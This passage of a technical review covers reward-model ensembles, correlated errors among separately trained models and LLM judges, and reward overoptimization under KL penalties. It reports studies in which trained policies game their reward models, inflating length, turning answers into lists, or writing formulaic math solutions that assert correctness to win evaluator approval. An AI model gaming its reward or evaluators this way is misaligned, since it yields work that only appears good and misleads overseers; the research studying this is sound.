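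true value lost = Cov[μ, w*(1 − exp(error/λ)/M)].

Here μ is a response's true value, w* is the factor that training on the true values would apply, and M is the average of exp(error/λ) under the policy that this training would produce. The covariance is over the original model's responses. Lowering λ amplifies every error through exp(error/λ).

Suppose the original model gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and a flawed one 1% of the time. The good response is worth 2 and the others are worth 0. The reward model scores the ordinary and good responses correctly but gives the flawed one a 3.

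| Penalty, λ | Average true value after training on true values | Average true value after training on the scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.28 | 1.71 |

With a strong penalty, the flawed response is too rare to matter. As the penalty weakens, training on the scores helps at first but later does harm, because the flawed response eventually displaces the good one.

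The exponential term doesn't always cause a loss. If the errors are independent of the true values, the covariance in the formula is zero. Training still favors overrated responses, but they are no worse on average than others. The errors instead make the policy move further from the original model for the same gain. If true values and errors are normal with equal variances, the KL divergence doubles. Kwa and colleagues prove that their threshold result for independent, light-tailed errors carries over to training, so the true value, if it has no upper limit, keeps rising as the penalty is weakened. The loss in the table arises because the overrated response is worse than the one it displaces.

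Monteiro Paes and colleagues then consider a policy trained on the average score of n reward models from independent training runs. Let r̄ be the average score that all possible runs would give a response. They prove that, as n grows, the policy's true value approaches that of the optimal policy for r̄, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true value for every response, the ensemble leads to the right policy. Otherwise, the runs share an error equal to r̄ minus the true value, and the policy converges to one that exploits it.

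The proof has two steps. First, the average of n independent scores differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Second, the true values of policies trained on two different sets of scores differ by at most a constant times the typical difference between the scores. In the worst case that constant is exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute value of any score.

With scores of up to 3, the constant is about 400 at λ = 1 and 325,000 at λ = 0.5. Keeping the same guarantee while halving the penalty would take about 650,000 times as many models. This is a worst case, and real ensembles may converge much faster. But a weaker penalty amplifies both the shared errors and the model-specific errors that remain in a finite ensemble.

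Suppose half of all training runs produce a reward model that gives the flawed response a score of 3, and the other half produce one that correctly gives it 0. Its average score is 1.5, less than the good response's 2, and a policy trained on a very large ensemble at λ = 0.25 has an average true value of 1.96, so averaging almost completely solves the problem. But if five runs in six make the mistake, the average score is 2.5, and the policy's average true value is only 1.10. It falls to 0.11 at λ = 0.1, and adding models doesn't help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that this explains "herding", in which policies trained against an ensemble exploit the mistakes that all its members share.

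### Does disagreement reveal the shared error?

It would be convenient if the models' disagreement about an option warned of errors in their average score. Disagreement on one option is

D = (1/J) × the sum over models of (model j's score − average score)².

Each score is the true value plus c plus u_j, so the average score is the true value plus c plus the average of the u_j. Subtracting the average from a score removes the true value and c, so disagreement depends only on the model-specific errors u_j.

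Its expected size follows from a familiar identity: the average squared distance from the mean equals the average of the squares minus the square of the mean. Applied to the errors, it says that disagreement equals the average squared error of the individual models minus the squared error of their average. Taking expectations,

expected disagreement = σ² − σ²[1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

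This assumes the scores are on a common scale. If one model gives every option a higher score than the others do, that also adds to the disagreement.

So disagreement measures how much averaging has already helped. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, uses a version of this identity for probabilities. Its measure of disagreement equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member on the Brier score, the usual squared-error measure for probability forecasts.

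Compare two ensembles of four models. In both, each model's error has a variance of 4.

| | Mostly model-specific errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 3.96 |
| Variance of each model-specific error | 4 | 0.04 |
| Expected disagreement | 3 | 0.03 |
| Variance of the averaged error | 1 | 3.97 |
| Bound on overstatement, best of 1,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

The first ensemble's average is more reliable than the second's, even though its members disagree with each other a hundred times as much. Choosing the ensemble whose members agree more would therefore give the less reliable average.

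Disagreement and the variance of the averaged error add up to 4 in both columns. An analyst who knew this total could treat low disagreement as a warning that the models share their errors. But she would need the true values of some options to measure the total. Without it, low disagreement could equally well mean that all four models are accurate.

Debate can make language models agree more without reducing the error they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič showed each model in a team the others' answers and had it revise its own. After three rounds, the spread within teams had fallen by 93%, while the shared part of the error had changed by less than 1%. Models that revised their answers without seeing the others' gained at least as much accuracy as those that debated.

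### Error bars from an ensemble

A standard error calculated from the spread of the models' scores is too small for their average, because the spread doesn't include the error the models share. With four models, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this method gives an expected error variance of 0.125, when the real figure is 0.625. With a hundred models it gives 0.005, when the real figure is 0.505. With an estimate that low, the shrinkage formula would keep almost the entire score, and larger ensembles would make the analyst more confident without making the scores much more accurate.

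Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Position* with a simple curve-fitting task. On the left side of the range, the true curve oscillates and the data contain almost no noise. The networks in the ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so their predictions shared the same error and differed little. Their estimates of the noise in the data also wrongly included this error.

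Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also miss some model-specific error. The members of a typical ensemble learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 separate samples of data, with ten random starts for each, and found that predictions varied more than an ensemble trained on one sample would suggest. Members trained on one sample share the errors caused by its chance features, so their disagreement doesn't reflect those errors.

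The variance of several models' scores for an option is a lower bound on the models' average squared error, but not on the squared error of their average score. Suppose an option is worth 10 and four models score it 4, 7, 13 and 16. The variance is 22.5, but the average score is exactly right.

### Why no analysis of the scores can find it

A cleverer statistic than disagreement wouldn't solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Let q(x) be the true value of option x, and let e_j(x) be model j's error on it, so that the model's score is q(x) + e_j(x). Take any function h(x) that averages zero over the options. Now imagine a second world in which the true value is q(x) + h(x) and every model's error is e_j(x) − h(x). Each model's score in that world is

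[q(x) + h(x)] + [e_j(x) − h(x)] = q(x) + e_j(x),

the same as before. Every score of every model on every option is identical in the two worlds, and so is anything an analyst could calculate from the scores, including the disagreement and the correlations between models. But the error of the average score differs by h(x).

The only constraint on h is that it averages zero, which keeps the average error at zero, as the search bound assumes. If h is high for gravel routes and low for the rest, the scores are the same whether gravel routes are a real shortcut or every model overrates them. One choice of h makes the true value equal the ensemble's average score on every option, so the ensemble is perfect. Another makes all options equally valuable, so the ensemble's ranking is pure error. A third reverses the ranking, so the option with the highest score is the worst.

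Afrin and Shihab's result is more general than the similar gravel yard example, because it doesn't depend on normal distributions or on any particular number of models or options. Adding a thousand models that share the error doesn't remove it, just as scoring a thousand more yard routes with one model doesn't.

She can still have good reason to think some of these worlds are more plausible than others. For example, few people would believe that a well-tested model ranks everything backwards. But her reasons must come from something other than the scores, such as measurements of what some options are really worth, or an assumption about which kinds of error the models are likely to share.

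## Why do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Separately trained models make the same mistakes mainly because they learn from similar, often identical, data. They may also start from the same pretrained model, share a design, lack the same information, or extend the same pattern too far. Most ensembles vary only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so most of these causes remain. Choosing models from different companies also helps less than one might expect.

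### Where shared errors come from

Models trained separately on the same biased labels can all learn the bias. Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, with the probability that someone prefers A to B modeled as 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. The score gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so every reward model that fits the data well will score the longer answer about 0.41 too high relative to the shorter one. Training with a new random seed or collecting more ratings from the same people won't change this.

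More data can make errors more correlated while improving every model. Suppose the shared error and the model-specific error each have a variance of 1, so the correlation across models is 0.5. If more data cuts the model-specific variance to 0.1, the correlation rises to 1/1.1, or 0.91, even though each model's total error variance falls from 2 to 1.1. A very large ensemble has an error variance of 1 either way, so its advantage over a single model shrinks from 1 to 0.1.

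Models also make the same mistake when their training data leave out something important. Suppose the delivery robot's models learn from human drivers' logs. Crossing the gravel yard takes 10 minutes when it is dry and 20 when it is wet, and the drivers crossed only when they could see that it was dry. If the logs don't record how wet the yard was, every well-fitted model will predict 10 minutes. But a robot that crosses in all weather will average 15 minutes if half the days are wet.

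Models can also make the same mistakes because they share a pretrained base, a large model that developers adapt for several purposes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that language models gave to multiple-choice questions. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, probably because Meta built one, which also accepts images, on a close relative of the other. Names don't always reveal such links. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

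Architecture and training objective matter too. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarial examples transferred only weakly between ordinary image classifiers but better between classifiers trained to resist attacks, even when the architectures differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests this happens because such training makes networks rely on the same recognizable parts of objects, so an attack on those parts affects many networks at once. Training that makes each network harder to fool can therefore make the networks' remaining errors more alike.

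Separately trained models can also make the same mistake when they extrapolate. Suppose x kilometers of gravel delay a route by x² minutes, and the training routes have between 0 and 1 kilometer of gravel, evenly spread. The straight line that best fits these routes is x − 1/6. It predicts a delay of 4.8 minutes for a route with 5 kilometers of gravel, but the true delay is 25 minutes. If each model fits a line to its own random sample of 100 routes, the predictions for this route have a standard deviation of only about 0.15 minutes, so they are all about 20 minutes too low.

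Neural networks can fit curves, but the output of a network built from ReLU units, a very common type, also follows a straight line far enough out in any direction. Different seeds may produce different slopes there, so an ensemble's predictions may differ more for the long route, but no member can match a curve that keeps bending.

| Source of shared error | Effect of a new seed | What would need to change |
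|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | None | The people or instructions behind the labels |
| A variable missing from the data | None | What the sensors or logs record |
| A common pretrained base | None, unless developers also repeat the pretraining | The base, and perhaps the data behind it |
| Architecture and objective | Changes details, but not general tendencies | The design or the training method |
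| Extrapolation | May change the slope, but not the general shape | The design, or data from the new region |

### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even if they have different architectures and were trained on separate samples of data. This can happen even when the networks' errors are only weakly correlated. In the earlier example of a plan with 10,000 inputs, every weight was wrong by 0.01, and a search found a plan that the model overrated by 100. Suppose a second model's weights are also wrong by 0.01, and its errors have the same sign as the first model's on 55% of the inputs. Across random plans, the two models' errors have a correlation of only 0.1. But the second model overrates the search's plan by 5,500 × 0.01 − 4,500 × 0.01 = 10, about twice the largest error it would make on a million random plans.

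In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns, which predict the correct label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, whether or not people notice it. Two networks trained on similar photographs are therefore likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so the same change can mislead both.

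To test this, researchers took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly, so that a trained network put it in a different class. They then relabeled the photograph with that class, so an image that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". New networks trained on these images classified ordinary photographs correctly 63.3% of the time when the researchers picked the new labels at random, and 43.7% when they always replaced a given class with the same other class. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. With fixed replacements, a network that relied on visible shapes would have gotten ordinary photographs wrong, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes.

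Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on relabeled images they had made using one network. Adversarial examples for that network transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those images. This fits the explanation, though five is a small sample.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two challenges to their account. Gabriel Goh found that the altered images with random labels also contain some visible evidence for those labels, which could account for a small part of the accuracy. This doesn't explain the result with fixed replacements, where that evidence points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that can't teach a network to classify ordinary photographs, so fragile patterns can't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs",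 meaning blind spots in one network's weights, and averaging reduces model-specific errors of this kind.

People can also see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

A network that represents more features than it has internal dimensions must let some of them overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlaps. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested whether attacks on one network also worked on networks trained from different seeds. When the data contained correlations across all the features, the networks arranged their features similarly and 98% of attacks transferred. The figure fell to 33% when features were correlated only within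 pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. A new seed can therefore change only the errors that the data don't determine.

The type of attack also matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared attacks on classifiers that detect faked media. Transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same basic network design for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for another. Two models that seem to make independent errors under one search may therefore fail together under another.

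### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
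| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, models' accuracy predicted shared mistakes much better than whether they shared a developer. Some of this could come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and count as making the same mistake.

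Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes matched job descriptions. The models' differences from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the shared error, because any mistake in a human rating enters every model's measured error. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the standard of comparison cannot be distinguished from an error common to all the models. If two models and the human ratings all had independent errors with a variance of 1, the measured correlation between the models' errors would be 0.5.

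Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly should agree on about 65% of them even if their errors are unrelated, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

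If those two models agreed on 80% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every answer, not just its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Similarity would rise this way if better training removed model-specific errors faster than shared ones, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Their early analysis also suggested that Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not add enough diversity.

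Shared mistakes distort grading when one model judges another. In the same paper, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Nine judges worth about two

Many developers have several language models vote on the quality of a response. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

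The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was fewer than one.

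On three other datasets, the panel was equivalent to between 1.99 and 2.48 independent judges. Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94. Ambiguous sentences are not the main reason the number is so low, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

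*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten judges with public weights. The ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on one dataset, and to 3.36 and 2.89 on two others.

### When does every model fail at once?

The effective number depends only on the average correlation between pairs of models, and this doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example of three models. It is equivalent to the following two sets of questions:

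| Question | Models that are wrong in set X | Models that are wrong in set Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In sets X and Y, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter. Independent errors would give the same figures, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in set Y and on none in set X, whereas if all three models' errors were independent, the share would be an eighth.

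A majority vote is right on three questions out of four in set Y, but only one in set X. Set Y is still more dangerous for a search. Suppose the questions are options, and a model that gets one wrong overrates it by 1. The error of the average score has the same variance in both sets, but a search can find an option that the average overrates by 1 in set Y, and by at most 2/3 in set X.

Chen then measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. In a simpler version of the comparison, the prediction was accurate for pairs of models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. This makes sense if every model fails on a few of the same problems, because adding models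 then can't reduce joint failure below the share of those problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems. Chen included only problems with a reference solution that passed the tests, so faulty tests are an unlikely explanation.

Multiple-choice questions can hide the fact that every model would fail without the answer options. At least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly. If all 52 guessed at random among four options, the chance of all of them missing a given question would be about three in ten million. Chen removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. The smaller number of models explains some of the difference. The count also depends on the five language models that graded the answers, and it ranged from 3 under more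 lenient rules to 19 under stricter ones.

### Would more diverse models solve the problem?

If similar models make similar mistakes, an obvious response is to combine models that differ more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

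p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. However, the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model from another family can make more mistakes, which offsets the benefit of making different ones.

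Kohli's results give little support to choosing judges by company either. Judges from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs spanned two families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

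Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared combining answers from different models of similar accuracy with combining several answers from the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 in the single-model group. With three answers each, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. But when Chen tried every trio from a pool of 15 models, without matching their accuracy, a majority vote on the harder questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the trio.

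Some differences between models also reduce shared mistakes more than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured shared structure by how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Models with less shared structure chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes after controlling for shared structure. Groups of five models chosen for structural diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

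These experiments mostly involve language models answering questions with known answers, so the correlations for world models that score plans could be higher or lower. The training data or the evidence models see may also matter more than the choice of models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated reviewers who all saw the same faulty evidence. Switching to different models barely helped, but giving the reviewers separate evidence prevented most of the failures. Likewise, ten different architectures trained on the old driving logs would all predict 10 minutes for the gravel yard, but one simple model could learn the difference between wet and dry crossings if the logs included both and labeled each one.

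## What happens when a search is run against an ensemble?

Searching against an ensemble's score usually finds better options than searching against a single model's score, and the ensemble's score overstates their value less. But long training can still lead to options that score well only because of errors all the members share, and cautious ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest one, don't prevent this.

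### Synthetic labels and human labels

Researchers need a measure of true value to tell whether a search has gone wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 46,000 pairs of responses, then trained five smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they first reversed a quarter of the labels at random, to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five models had the same pretrained base and the same labels, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained language model learns to predict preferences.

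Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and replies from an AI assistant. They pretrained five language models from scratch, each with its own seed and sample of text, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. They repeated this at three model sizes. From these models they built fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members share the same pretraining, and pretraining ensembles, whose five members were each pretrained separately. As a measure of true quality, they used a larger reward model trained on the same human data.

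The source of the labels matters because a gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it scores long answers higher, then long answers are better, and a small model that learns this pattern is not in error. If human raters had the same bias towards long answers, every ensemble member trained on their labels would learn the same error.

Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. For the largest summarization models, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Changing the seed therefore revealed an overstatement of 0.25, less than half the 0.53 revealed by changing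 the pretraining. Any error common to all 25 models would raise all three averages equally, so neither difference would include it.

### Picking the best response from a sample

Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and chose the one with the highest combined score. They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Measured by the gold model, ensembles improved the final choice by up to about 30% over single models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But with the wrong labels, choosing by the mean led to overoptimization, where the gold score fell as the number of samples grew beyond some point. The other two rules avoided this. One member that badly overrates a response can raise the mean but not the minimum.

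With human preferences, the gains were smaller. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one from the same policy. With the largest reward models, the win rate was 85.3% when a single model did the picking. These are the win rates for ensembles of the same size of model:

| Way of combining the scores | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|
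| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Using different pretraining helped more than any change to the rule for combining scores. The mean was the best rule for both kinds of ensemble, except that with the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

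Rules like the minimum also require scores that are comparable across models. Preference labels determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so all of a model's scores for that prompt can shift by an arbitrary constant. The minimum would then come from whichever model had the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this with a small training penalty that kept each pair's scores centered near zero.

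Afrin and Shihab ran a newer test that separates the number of judges from the quality of each judge. They formed all 31 possible panels from five judges, counting single judges as panels, and had each panel choose from the same candidate answers to school math problems, up to 32 per problem. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel reduced overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. It also raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

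No other rule reliably picked better answers than the plain mean. On the 120 test problems, the mean of all five judges picked a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement, and weights based on the covariance of the judges' errors each picked 13, and the best single judge picked 9. At least one of the 32 candidates was correct for 44 of the problems, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have picked a correct answer. Only the covariance weights kept overstatement as low as the plain mean did. The test is small, and the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so one or two lucky picks could change the ranking of the rules.

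Averaging several models' scores can reduce the overstatement of the chosen option's value more than it improves the choice itself. Suppose a search picks the best of 32 options, and the true values and each model's errors are normal with a variance of 1. Averaging four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the error variance to 0.625. The expected overstatement then falls by 31%, from 1.46 to 1.01, while the expected true value of the chosen option rises by 11%, from 1.46 to 1.62.

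Afrin and Shihab saw a similar pattern in an earlier comparison of one judge with a panel of four, using answers from two small language models. The panel reduced overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced regret by only 10% and 16%. That comparison measured quality with another reward model, which is risky because reward models can disagree. Two that they considered for this purpose had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

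### Training a policy against the ensemble

Training moves a policy much further than sampling does. When Coste and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

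With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores for the policy's responses grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards responses that only some members overrated, and a variance penalty can stop this kind of exploitation.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They trained policies to convergence with KL penalties of different strengths. These are the average scores that the larger evaluation model gave to the resulting summaries when the reward came from the smallest reward models:

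| KL penalty, λ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With a strong penalty, all three policies stayed close to where they started, and the choice of reward hardly mattered. With the weakest penalty, the pretraining ensemble prevented most of the collapse, but its policy scored slightly worse than one that barely moved. Subtracting the standard deviation from that ensemble's mean lowered the score to −0.96. For the fine-tuning ensemble, the median gave −1.94, which was lower than the average single model's score.

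With the largest reward models, the evaluation score was still rising at the weakest penalty, for both single models and ensembles. But the evaluation model had been trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it could share their errors and miss the resulting damage. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare the responses. In these comparisons, the win rate fell as some policies moved further from their starting point.

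### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the responses to look for habits that training had produced. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% to about 50%, both when they trained against the mean of a pretraining ensemble and when they trained against three of its five members separately. The raters had shown no preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected.

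Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but training pushed both far beyond anything in the raters' data. In a third task, the reward models scored summaries of news articles for consistency with the article. Those summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers measured these changes but not how much each one reduced quality.

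Conservative rules lower a response's score when the models disagree about it, and there was little disagreement here. Suppose five models score two flawed responses, A and B, that are both worth 0. One model overrates A by 10, and the other four score it correctly. All five overrate B, by 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3.

| Way of combining the scores | Response A, one model's mistake | Response B, a shared mistake |
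|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1.7 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −2.0 | 1.8 |

The conservative rules correct fully for A but hardly at all for B. They can also lead a search towards errors that the ensemble's members share. The mean rates the two responses equally, but the other three rules all rank B above A.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the members agreed. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where the training data leave room for doubt, but they can agree far too much about responses unlike any in the data. Training moves a policy toward those unfamiliar responses, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is the herding that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive for ensembles with a shared error.

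### When the most optimistic member decides

Some planners have used an ensemble in the opposite way, by trusting whichever member predicts the best outcome. The aim is to encourage exploration, because a robot that assumes unfamiliar actions will turn out well tries them, and the results correct the model. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained policies this way inside an ensemble of world models. At each simulated step, they ran every model and kept the highest predicted reward and the most promising next state.

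The least accurate models supplied these predictions most often, because their predictions were furthest from the average. This is the optimizer's curse applied to models instead of options. Adding models made the problem worse. In a simple pendulum-balancing task, the policy needed an average of 2,000 steps of real experience with three models, 2,775 with five and 5,850 with ten. When the researchers excluded models whose predicted returns were too far from the ensemble's average, the figure for ten models fell to 3,300. Such a filter removes outliers, so it can't remove an error that has moved the average.

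A bad model is likely to give the lowest prediction as well as the highest. Suppose three models have independent, unbiased normal errors, two with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 3. The worst model gives the highest prediction 43% of the time and the lowest 43% of the time, so the maximum and the minimum each come from it more often than from either of the others. This may be partly why the minimum rarely beats the mean.

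### Four evaluators and a long training run

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to solve school math problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" At first, the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as high as that of a model trained with the true answers.

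When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model being trained and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but late in training accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

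Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A single very low score would therefore have greatly reduced the policy's reward.

Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the evaluator the true answer to a small share of the problems worked much better than adding three more evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly at 1%. These experiments used small models and a single set of math problems. The training objective also had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its original behavior.

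### Is a weaker search safe?

Sampling doesn't move a policy very far from its original behavior. The KL divergence is at most 2.5 for the best of 32 responses, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 8.4 for the best of 12,500. Some of Coste and colleagues' training runs exceeded 150, but they estimated divergence differently for training, so the comparison is rough.

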